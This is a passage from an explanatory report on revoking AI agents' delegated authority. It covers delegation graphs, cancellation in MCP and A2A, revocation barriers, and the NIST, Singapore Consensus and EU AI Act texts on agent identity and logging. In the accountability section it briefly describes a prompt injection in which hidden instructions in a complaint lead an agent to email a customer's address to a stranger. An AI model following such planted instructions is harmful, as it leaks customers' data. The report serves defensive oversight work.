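`T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})`

Here `reach(G)` is the set of agents that have a path from a root, and `G \ {e}` is the graph without the withdrawn delegation `e`. The agents in `T`, which should lose access, are exactly those whose every path from a root ran through `e`.

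For example, a company authorises a scheduling agent, A, and a billing agent, B. Both authorise a lookup agent, C, to read customer records, and C authorises a translation agent, D. If A withdraws its delegation to C, both C and D keep their access because B still authorises C. But if only A had authorised C, both C and D would have to lose access, even if D belonged to another organisation.

| Delegations | Agents with a path before | Agents with a path after A's delegation to C ends | Agents that lose access |
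|---|---|---|---|
| A and B authorise C, and C authorises D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | None |
| Only A authorises C, and C authorises D | A, C, D | A | C and D |

The usual method, a tree cascade, removes the receiving agent and everything downstream of it. This works when each agent has one source. If B also authorises C, however, the cascade stops C and D even though billing still legitimately depends on them. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. Other systems cascade only through the agents that the withdrawing organisation can see. If A was C's only source, such a system would stop C but leave D, at the other organisation, with access it should have lost. This is called under-revocation.

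During an attack, an administrator may still want to stop more than the rule requires. If a thief has C's key, the company should disable C itself, because the thief would otherwise keep access through B's delegation. Liu and colleagues accept broader methods for stopping an attack. Their rule is for ending one working relationship without ending others.

### Two delegations withdrawn together

A and B might both withdraw their delegations to C at the same moment, perhaps because the company is closing a project. A program that applies the rule to each withdrawal separately would remove nobody, because each time it would treat the other delegation as still valid. C and D would stay active, although neither has any source of authority left.

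The correct calculation deletes both arrows before it looks for paths:

`T({A→C, B→C}, G) = {C, D}`

A program can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, as long as it deletes A's arrow before considering B's. The mistake occurs when both calculations start from the original graph, which could easily happen if two parts of a system process the requests in parallel.

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, using 39,991 combinations of two to four delegations. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations, but never missed more than five. They deliberately sampled delegations to agents with several sources, where the mistake is possible, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often it happens in companies. But companies are likely to withdraw many delegations at once after someone steals a key, which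 is also when an overlooked agent could do the most harm.

### The replay of 500 workflow runs

To find out how much the choice of method matters, Liu and colleagues ran agent workflows in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 traces containing 2,000 delegations. The agents belonged to 20 separately administered domains, representing different organisations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority.

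The researchers then replayed the traces and withdrew delegations one at a time. In 320 cases, the withdrawal affected a shared agent that had another valid source. The rule kept the agent's access every time, while the tree cascade always removed it. Since the runs were repeats, these cases are probably 16 different withdrawals counted 20 times each.

Across a wider set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of cases. A cascade confined to one domain did so in 49%, but it left agents active in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have extended to another domain.

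The rule was right every time because Liu and colleagues used it to define the right answer. The other methods' failures are better evidence, but their number depends on how often agents share helpers, and the researchers designed these workflows themselves. To see whether sharing also occurs elsewhere, they extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, at least one component had several sources. Only 18 graphs had no loops, which the researchers' model requires, and in those the tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the arrows. This percentage is only a rough indication, because an application's code shows which components can hand work to which others, but not exactly who authorised whom. Still, shared helpers seem common enough for a company to expect them.

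D's organisation also needs a way to check a withdrawal made elsewhere. In VERA, the organisation that delegates authority signs each delegation, and the receiving agent's organisation signs a list of every delegation the agent has accepted. Without that list, somebody could hide B's delegation to make C look cut off. The software rejected all 260 attempts to hide a delegation and all 500 withdrawals signed by somebody who had no right to make them. For 2,000 agents, working out who loses access took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures took just under half a second. The software does this once per revocation rather than at every call, so it adds little delay.

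VERA does not cover the delivery of withdrawal messages. D's organisation can apply a withdrawal only after receiving it, so a lost message would leave D active. Similarly, gateways that were cut off in the Keycloak experiments kept allowing calls.

### When one valid source is not enough

Under the rule, any one valid source of authority is enough. That suits a lookup agent that two departments use independently, but not a large refund that needs approval from both the head of support and the finance department. If finance withdrew its approval, the head of support's approval would remain, and the rule would still let the agent pay the refund. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a company needs a different formula when an action requires every source, or some minimum number of them.

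A company should also check that its sources of authorisation are independent. If B authorised C only because A had vetted C, B's delegation still counts as valid after A withdraws, although the reason for it has gone.

To apply the rule, the company needs a record of each delegation, because a list of agents' current permissions doesn't show where each permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export under authority from its manager. Before the export runs, the organisation revokes the manager's authority. If the agent's permission depended entirely on the manager, the export must not run, but it may run if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Until the revocation, the list of permissions is the same in both cases.

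The missing information grows quickly with the number of agents. Choi and colleagues prove that, for `N` agents, even a complete table of which agents have paths to which others can leave `N(N − 1)/2` yes-or-no facts about the delegations undecided. For twenty support agents, that is 190 facts, any of which could determine whether an agent keeps its access after a future revocation.

They also tested whether AI models could make such decisions, using 16 pairs of histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite answers. Given a short extract of past events, four openly available models got both answers right in at most two pairs. When the researchers added the correct decision from a trusted record, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extract may have left out the delegation that determined the answer, so the low scores are weak evidence about the models' reasoning.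 They are still a good reason to let software with the full record decide whether a scheduled export may run, rather than rely on the agent's memory of its own authority.

### Cancelling a task does not close its authority

An administrator who wants to stop work in progress will probably try to cancel it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a draft extension for long tasks, in which a server returns a task number and the agent's software asks for the result later. The software can also ask the server to cancel the task. The server has to acknowledge the request, but according to MCP's *Tasks*, it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may keep running and even end with the status "completed".

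Under the same specification, the software that requested the cancellation may immediately delete everything it has stored about the task, without checking how the task ended. A company that needs proof should keep the task number and continue checking until the server reports a final status.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to give one another work, also has a cancel command. According to *Method*, a Google Cloud reference page, developers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The lack of updates is not evidence that nothing more will happen, and it might make a late effect harder to notice.

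There is a good reason for such cautious promises. By the time a cancellation arrives, the work may have passed a point from which the server cannot bring it back. Zhou and Zhang make the same argument about revocation, whose power depends on how far an operation has progressed:

| State of the work at revocation | What revoking the agent's access does | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
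| The agent has not yet sent the request | Blocks it | Nothing, if every system enforces the revocation |
| The agent has read data and stored it | Blocks further reading | Controls on the use and release of the stored copy |
| A service has accepted the request | Does not cancel it | Cooperation from that service |
| The request timed out and its outcome is unknown | Blocks a retry | An answer from the service about the original request |
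| A recipient has received the information | Cannot recall it | No technical remedy |

If an agent's connection times out while it is buying a part, the company may already own the part. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating it as possibly bought until the supplier confirms what happened. Otherwise, another agent with valid authority might buy a second one.

### A message and a reservation that outlast the agent

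Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent's work still takes effect after an administrator has taken all the usual steps to stop the agent. In a support-desk version of this case, support-agent-17 reserves a replacement pump for customer 4471 with a parts supplier at 9:03. At 9:04 it queues a message asking a repairs agent to confirm the order at noon. At 9:05 an administrator cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and by 9:06 the agent's program has stopped.

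At noon the repairs agent reads the message and confirms the order, and the supplier ships the pump. This requires neither the revoked token nor a restart of support-agent-17, because the queue accepted the message while the token was still valid.

Shutting down the repairs agent as well would prevent the pump order, but that agent may also work for the warranty department under separate authority. In that case, VERA's rule would correctly keep it active. The order could still go through, because the agent would still have a message that originated under the revoked authority.

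Zhu and Wang's remedy has four main steps:

1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger gives the support desk's authority a version number. At 9:05 the ledger retires version 1, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it or extend old ones. In the same operation, the ledger fixes the list of systems that could act under version 1 and the list of messages already on their way between them.
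2. **Place a barrier at each system that can act.** The queue, the repairs agent's tools and the supplier's ordering system each start refusing requests made under version 1. The barriers do not go up simultaneously. If the supplier's is in place at 9:07, an order confirmed at 9:06 goes through, and the supplier must issue a receipt that ties the order to the old authority.
3. **Account for every handoff.** Each message has its own identifier. The sender records that it sent the message, and the receiver records whether it accepted the message, refused it at the barrier or let it expire.
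4. **Collect signed statements.** Each system signs a statement about its barrier, its unfinished work, its handoffs and anything it could not determine. A separate program checks the statements and combines them.

The barriers are necessary because retiring the authority only prevents new permissions. The message from 9:04 already has permission, so it will take effect unless a system rejects it. Each system only has to check whether a request arrived before or after its own barrier, so the company does not have to compare clocks at different suppliers.

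The accounting in step 3 catches messages that are in transit between systems during a check. The queue could correctly report that it is empty just after sending a message, and the repairs agent could correctly report that it has no work just before receiving it. Together, the two reports would suggest that nothing remains, although the message is about to arrive. Comparing totals is also unreliable because a missing message and a duplicate could cancel out, so Zhu and Wang match messages by their identifiers.

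If the warranty department also wants the pump, the order can continue under that department's authority, but Zhu and Wang require an explicit switch. A new check must confirm that the warranty department's authority is valid and sufficient by itself, and the switch must leave the order unchanged, so nobody can use it to add a second pump. Without this rule, the repairs agent could carry out the support desk's old instructions just because it still had authority from somebody else.

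The procedure also handles actions that need more than one approval, which VERA's rule does not. For each piece of work, the system records which combinations of authorities are enough to permit it. If either the support desk or the warranty department could approve the pump, the order can switch to the other authority when one is retired. If both must approve it, retiring either authority ends the order's permission.

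### Finished, not finished, cannot tell

The checking program returns one of Zhu and Wang's three verdicts: Quiescent, Not-Quiescent or Indeterminate. Quiescent, or "finished", means that no listed system will accept anything more under the old authority, and that the company has a receipt for everything accepted before the barriers were in place. The repairs agent may still be doing warranty work, because the verdict covers only the retired authority. The verdict also applies to the future, as long as the barriers stay in place and work correctly, whereas "complete" in the Keycloak experiments applied only to a stated observation period.

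"Not finished" means that the program has found a specific problem, such as the message still waiting in the queue, which an administrator can then delete or switch to another authority. "Cannot tell" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the supplier has not confirmed its barrier. If the program finds a waiting message and the supplier also fails to answer, it returns "not finished", because one known problem is enough for that result.

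Neither of these verdicts changes to "finished" just because time has passed. A supplier that lost its connection at 9:10 might still ship the pump at noon, but many programs treat a task as over once they have received no messages for long enough.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built a working version on a single computer, with a file as the ledger and a separate program as the worker. The worker first scheduled an effect under the old authority. The researchers then tried different ways of stopping it:

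| Measures taken after the worker had scheduled its effect | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation, and retiring the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, retiring the authority, and a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Authority retired and barrier in place, then the ledger restarted | 1 | Refused |
| Authority retired and barrier in place, but another program had opened the ledger beforehand | 1 | Refused |

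The comparison shows that only the barrier stopped work already under way. In each of the first five runs, the worker had scheduled the same effect and acknowledged the cancellation before attempting it.

Ten other cases tested the remaining rules. In one, the worker needed two authorities together but presented only one, and the system refused it. In another, two effects got through before the barrier, and the program did not report "finished" until it had a receipt for each. Two cases with missing evidence ended in "cannot tell". All 17 cases had the outcome the researchers had specified.

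The results from a separately written checker matched all 17 outcomes. The researchers then altered records in 44 ways and recalculated all the hashes so that each altered record looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 because it computed what should have happened from the recorded events instead of relying on the hashes. One alteration changed a message's sending time to after the authority had been retired, when nobody could have sent it.

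This is a stronger check than a hash chain alone, but it relied on knowing which 17 cases to expect. Like any check of a log, it could also miss an event that the software had recorded falsely from the start.

The tests used no real suppliers, so the perfect scores are evidence only that the software follows its own rules. The "effects" were harmless entries in a local file, and Zhu and Wang state that labels such as MCP and A2A in the tests do not stand for working connections to those services. They also prove mathematically that the program never wrongly returns "finished", assuming, among other things, that every barrier works and that every relevant system is on the list.

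### Unlisted systems, opaque providers and effects that remain

Zhu and Wang's program, like the monitor in the Keycloak experiments, covers only the systems on its list, so it can return "finished" while an old, unlisted supplier portal still accepts orders. VERA has a similar weakness because it can follow only recorded delegations. An incomplete list is worse in one respect than a supplier that does not respond, because the missing response at least leads to a result of "cannot tell".

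Even some suppliers on the list will not provide the evidence. If a supplier offers no way to ask about pending orders, refuses to install a barrier and never confirms that an order has expired, the company cannot find out whether the supplier still has an order for the pump that it will ship at noon. Zhu and Wang therefore accept that "cannot tell" may be permanent.

For now, this could be the usual verdict for work that involves outside services. The cancel commands in MCP and A2A don't prove that effects have ended, and suppliers would have to build something new to provide the kind of signed statements Zhu and Wang want. A company can get part of the benefit from systems it runs itself. If its own queue checked the authority again when delivering the message at noon, as well as when accepting it at 9:04, the repairs agent would never receive the request. The company could also send all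 orders through its own gateway and place the barrier there, although it would still have to ask the supplier about orders that had already gone through.

The old authority can also have consequences after 9:05 despite the verdict. If the repairs agent confirmed the order at 9:06 and the supplier issued a receipt, the program can return "finished" while the pump is on its way. Sending the pump back would be a new action that requires authority that is still valid. If support-agent-17 was the only agent that could cancel orders with that supplier, the company should give somebody else that permission before it revokes the agent's access.

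## What NIST, the Singapore Consensus and EU law ask for

A law or an agreed standard could require a parts supplier to install a barrier or sign a statement about its unfinished orders to prove that an agent's work has ended. A customer's wish for that proof does not oblige the supplier to do either. Three public texts are relevant to agents' identities and records. NIST's concept paper of February 2026 proposes a demonstration that companies may copy or ignore. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for AI safety, and its companion report recommends ways to manage agents. The EU AI Act is law, and regulators can fine companies that break it.

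### NIST's proposed demonstration

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose doing this for AI agents and suggest three possible uses:

- helping staff with everyday work, such as managing calendars and assessing policy documents
- analysing security information, and recommending or taking action
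- developing and deploying software.

The project would start with companies' own agents, which are easier to observe and control, and would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore not cover the agent that copied WorkOS's customer records.

Booth and colleagues want to reuse existing standards where they can. For the support desk, the main ones could do the following:

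| Standard | What it could do for support-agent-17 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Give the agent tokens with limited permissions |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a system who has signed in |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect the agent to tools and data |
| SPIFFE | Give the agent's running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove the agent's identity in several systems |
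| Next Generation Access Control | Decide access from attributes of the agent and the data, and update the rules when an event occurs |

SCIM is the most relevant to ending access because an administrator could use it to remove the agent's identity from the database and the ticketing system together. But it doesn't handle sign-in or permissions, so tokens the agent already holds might still work.

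Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. On identification, Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be permanent or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Microsoft's and Cloudflare's existing approaches differ from each other on how long an identity lasts. An Entra identity can last for years, while Cloudflare's design treats every run as a new agent. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response from a vendor of digital identity software, proposes that an agent keep one identity, so that investigators can follow its history, but receive new permissions for each task or session.

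The questions on authorisation go beyond least privilege. They include whether an agent's permissions should change when it gets new tools, how it can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its identity to a person who approves its work. Another is how to judge the sensitivity of data the agent has combined. For example, a support agent might be allowed to read customers' addresses and the dates when they cannot receive a repair visit. Together, these could be used to list homes that are likely to be empty.

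On auditing, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep logs of their actions and intentions that others can verify and nobody can alter. They also ask about non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops an actor from denying an action. Actions are easier to log than intentions. A log can include the reasons an AI model gives, but research by Anthropic suggests that these do not always match how the model reached its decision.

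The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used some of them in an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, which criticises people for sharing their own credentials with agents, and companies for relying on keys that last too long. Like the six cyber security agencies, the post recommends giving each agent its own identity. It also recommends tying that identity to the user or system operating the agent.

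The project is still at an early stage. In the November talk, Galluzzo described it as planned, and NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI. NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and accepts new comments continuously. NIST has made more progress on related guidance. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series. Companies can use the token guidelines now, but NCCoE has not yet finished a guide to agent identity.

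### Traceable identity in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and was published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers, AI developers and staff of government safety institutes. They present it as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not as policy, so companies don't have to follow it. One priority is infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents so that others can trace their actions.

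The companion report covers current practice rather than research and sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is traceable identity, which means each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that have stated limits, expire, and can't be passed on. The support agent can still delegate work to the ticket-writing agent, but the ticket-writing agent should get its own credential instead of a copy of the support agent's.

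A traceable identity lets a parts supplier verify which company's agent is placing an order. If the order is wrong, an investigator can attribute it to that agent, and if the agent malfunctions, an administrator can intervene against the right one.

The companion report divides the work among several parties:

| Party | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model's origin and capabilities, and announce significant changes |
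| Agent developer | Build the systems that issue credentials and authenticate agents, and let agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what |
| Deployer, the organisation using the agent | Set identity policies for its own circumstances, manage credentials throughout their life, and have the agent's identity confirmed again after significant changes |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere |

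The model developer's role matters because an agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Suppose the company tests support-agent-17 in March, and the developer replaces the underlying model in April. An audit entry that names only support-agent-17 would look the same in both months. To know whether the March tests still apply, the company needs the developer to announce the change, and it should record the model's version with the agent's actions.

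Some agents exist for only seconds, which makes permanent credentials impractical. Their credentials can disappear with them, but their identifiers need to stay in the records so investigators can look them up months later. Other agents keep running after the employee who started them has signed out. The companion report asks organisations to decide whether such an agent's credentials should expire, transfer or need a new authorisation. It does not recommend a single option for every case, so a company could comply with quite a loose policy.

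### Which companies the EU AI Act's logging duties cover

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act set logging duties for high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples.

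An agent that reads complaints and files repair tickets would normally fall outside these categories. It would probably be high-risk if the company also let it judge whether customers were creditworthy enough for instalment plans, or rate the performance of support staff. The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

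The duties depend on whether a company is a provider or a deployer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains these terms as developers and users of AI systems. A company can be both if it builds a high-risk agent for its own use, or if it buys an ordinary support agent and repurposes it to rank job applicants.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when they design the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
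| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control |

Article 12 requires the logs to help people notice when a high-risk system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to help the provider and the deployer monitor it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must also contain certain details, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for other high-risk systems, so it does not explicitly require an agent's log to identify the grant the agent used or who approved it.

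Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change this. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to investigate an old fault. A researcher described the Copilot logging problem in August 2024, and Microsoft fixed it a year later. By then, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the entries from the first half of that period.

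The phrase "under their control" also limits the duties. If a high-risk agent reads records in an outside company's database, the deployer may control the agent's log but not the database's. An investigator would want to compare the two, but the Act's retention duty covers the logs the AI system generates and does not oblige every connected service to keep a matching log.

### When the duties apply

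The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The amending regulation dates from 8 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July.

The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The date for safety components of regulated products has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, none of the three articles yet requires a company to keep an agent's logs.

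Systems on the market before the rules apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies update agents often, so many agents may not stay exempt for long. A company choosing a high-risk agent now still has reason to check whether the agent can produce the logs, because adding logging later may mean rebuilding the software.

### From a log entry to someone who can answer for it

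The case for keeping these records is that they let a company trace an action to someone who can answer for it. For the lookup of customer 4471 at 9:14, the argument has three steps:

1. The database's log links the lookup to support-agent-17.
2. The agent's records link the lookup to grant 5120, which allowed it to read customer records.
3. The grant links to the head of support, who approved it and can explain why the agent had this access.

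SpruceID recommends a similar chain, in which every permission ultimately comes from a person or an organisation. If the head of support grants a permission and then resigns, the company must still be able to answer for it, so the record should include the post and the organisation as well as the name.

A company can trace an agent's action to somebody who can answer for it only if all three links hold. A shared key breaks the first link, as does running the agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. An unrecorded delegation breaks the second. The third breaks if the agent's sponsor is a developer who got the role by default and never knew why the support desk needed the agent. If a company can establish each link for 90% of its agents' actions, and the gaps are independent, it can trace only about 73% of the actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

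NIST warns that the habit of approving requests unread undermines non-repudiation. The log would correctly show that employee 208 approved an action, but the employee might never have considered it. SpruceID suggests that a request for more permissions should make sense to somebody who did not follow the task. This would help a reviewer judge later whether the approval was reasonable, but it wouldn't make a hurried employee read the request.

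### A log does not decide who is responsible

Suppose a complaint contains hidden instructions, and support-agent-17 follows them and emails a customer's address to a stranger. The chain leads to the head of support, who approved the agent's access a year earlier. But the agent's developer may have failed to separate instructions from data, the model's developer may have changed the model without notice, or an administrator may have allowed emails to any recipient. The head of support could be blamed simply because their name is in the log.

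The objection is correct that a log cannot settle who was at fault. A company or a court has to judge that from what each party had promised, what it knew and what it could have prevented. But the accountability argument depends only on the log identifying who has to answer questions. The head of support might show that the grant was reasonable and point to the administrator who set the email rules. Without the log, the inquiry might not even establish which agent sent the email.

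The Singapore Consensus divides the work among the parties, so investigators can check whether each one did its part. They can ask whether the model's developer announced the change and whether the agent's developer provided proof of authority. The companion report does not make anyone legally liable, but a company could put the same duties into its contracts.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Naming a junior employee who has no power to stop the agent would not meet this requirement. The same standard is useful for any company, because a person who can't change or end an agent's access can do little to correct a problem.

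### What detailed logs reveal about people

The records that make an agent traceable also contain information about customers and employees. Twenty support agents that each make 200 lookups a day would produce 520,000 entries in six months (130 working days). Those entries would show which customers complained and when. Each entry also names the employee the agent worked for, so a manager could use them to reconstruct what employee 208 did minute by minute.

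The companion report's principle of auditability could increase this exposure, because it recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning and even the plans it rejected. A rejected plan might mention a customer's illness that the agent left out of its reply. The report acknowledges that such logs can contain sensitive information and need their own protection, and SpruceID lists logging systems among the ways agents may leak data.

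Even a log that leaves out the contents of customers' records has to identify people, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) will usually apply to it, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. The GDPR limits these records in several ways:

- **Content.** The company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.
- **Use.** It may not freely reuse data collected for security investigations to rate employees.
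- **Access.** It must protect the log from people who have no reason to read it.
- **Retention.** It may not keep data that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.

The AI Act normally requires a deployer of a high-risk agent to keep the logs for at least six months, but the deployer needs a reason to keep personal data in them for five years. The Act sets no minimum for an ordinary support agent, so the company has to justify whatever period it chooses. It could keep full entries for a few months and then replace employees' and customers' names with codes, storing the key separately.

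Deletion can conflict with protection against tampering. In a simple hash chain, an auditor needs every entry to recalculate the fingerprints, so deleting an old entry stops part of the check from working. A company can avoid this by first combining each entry with a long random number, `r_i`, and putting only the resulting fingerprint, `c_i`, into the chain:

`c_i = H(r_i, entry_i)`

`h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)`

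While the company has the entry and its random number, an auditor can check them against `c_i`. When the retention period ends, the company deletes both and keeps `c_i`. An auditor can still verify the chain, and nobody can recover the entry by trying every customer number, because they would also have to guess the random number.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weighed customers' and workers' interests in such logs. A man who was both a customer and an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer records. The court held that customers have a right to know when and why somebody consulted their data, but not normally to know the names of employees who acted on the employer's instructions. An exception is possible if a customer needs the names to exercise data-protection rights effectively, but the employees' rights must also be considered.

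By the same reasoning, customer 4471 could probably find out that the company read the record at 9:14 to answer a complaint, but not that the agent was working for employee 208. The company would still keep the employee's identity for its own investigations. The employee also has an interest in knowing the log exists. The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

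Checking for revocation can also expose people. If the database checks every call with the token's issuer, the issuer learns where and when the agent is working, and perhaps for whom. SpruceID favours status lists, which let a system check whether a credential is still valid without creating a way to track its user. The drawback is the usual delay before a revocation takes effect when a system relies on a stored copy of the list.

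These measures make the conflict manageable but do not remove it. Leaving employee 208 out of the log would protect the employee better, but an investigator could then not tell who the agent acted for. Keeping the identity in a separate store that only investigators can open seems the better compromise, as long as the company also records who opens it.

### Revocation in the three texts

None of the texts requires a company to prove that a revocation took effect:

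| Text | Does it ask for revocation? | Does it ask for a record of it? | Does it ask for evidence that it took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | It asks how to revoke agents' keys and considers SCIM for revoking identities | Not specifically; it asks how to log agents' actions | No |
| Singapore Consensus, traceable identity | Not by name; it calls for credentials that expire and for managing them throughout their life | Not specifically; a separate principle covers logs of agents' decisions and actions | No |
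| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Not of credentials; deployers must suspend use if they suspect certain serious risks | Only if the revocation is an event that the system's log must cover | No |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system through a stop button or similar procedure. The Singapore Consensus's principle of interruptibility is that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls the agent cannot tamper with. Whoever controls the environment should also reverse the effects of the agent's actions where necessary. In the earlier example, that could mean cancelling the pump order as well as stopping support-agent-17.

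But actions can still happen under an agent's authority after it is stopped, and the evidence of this is held by gateways and outside services, not in the agent's own log. A company could therefore keep every log the AI Act requires and still be unable to show that an agent's access had ended.

For now, a company that wants this evidence has to ask for it in its contracts. It could require suppliers to state how long a revoked token may keep working, keep logs of refused calls, and confirm what happened to pending orders. A large customer may get such terms more easily than a small one, which is one reason a public standard would help.

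NIST could include a revocation test like the one Piszczek proposes in its demonstration. SpruceID has suggested a demonstration in which an agent works across several organisations under delegated authority and leaves a verifiable record of every action. That would suit such a test, but the proposal does not include revoking the agent's access.
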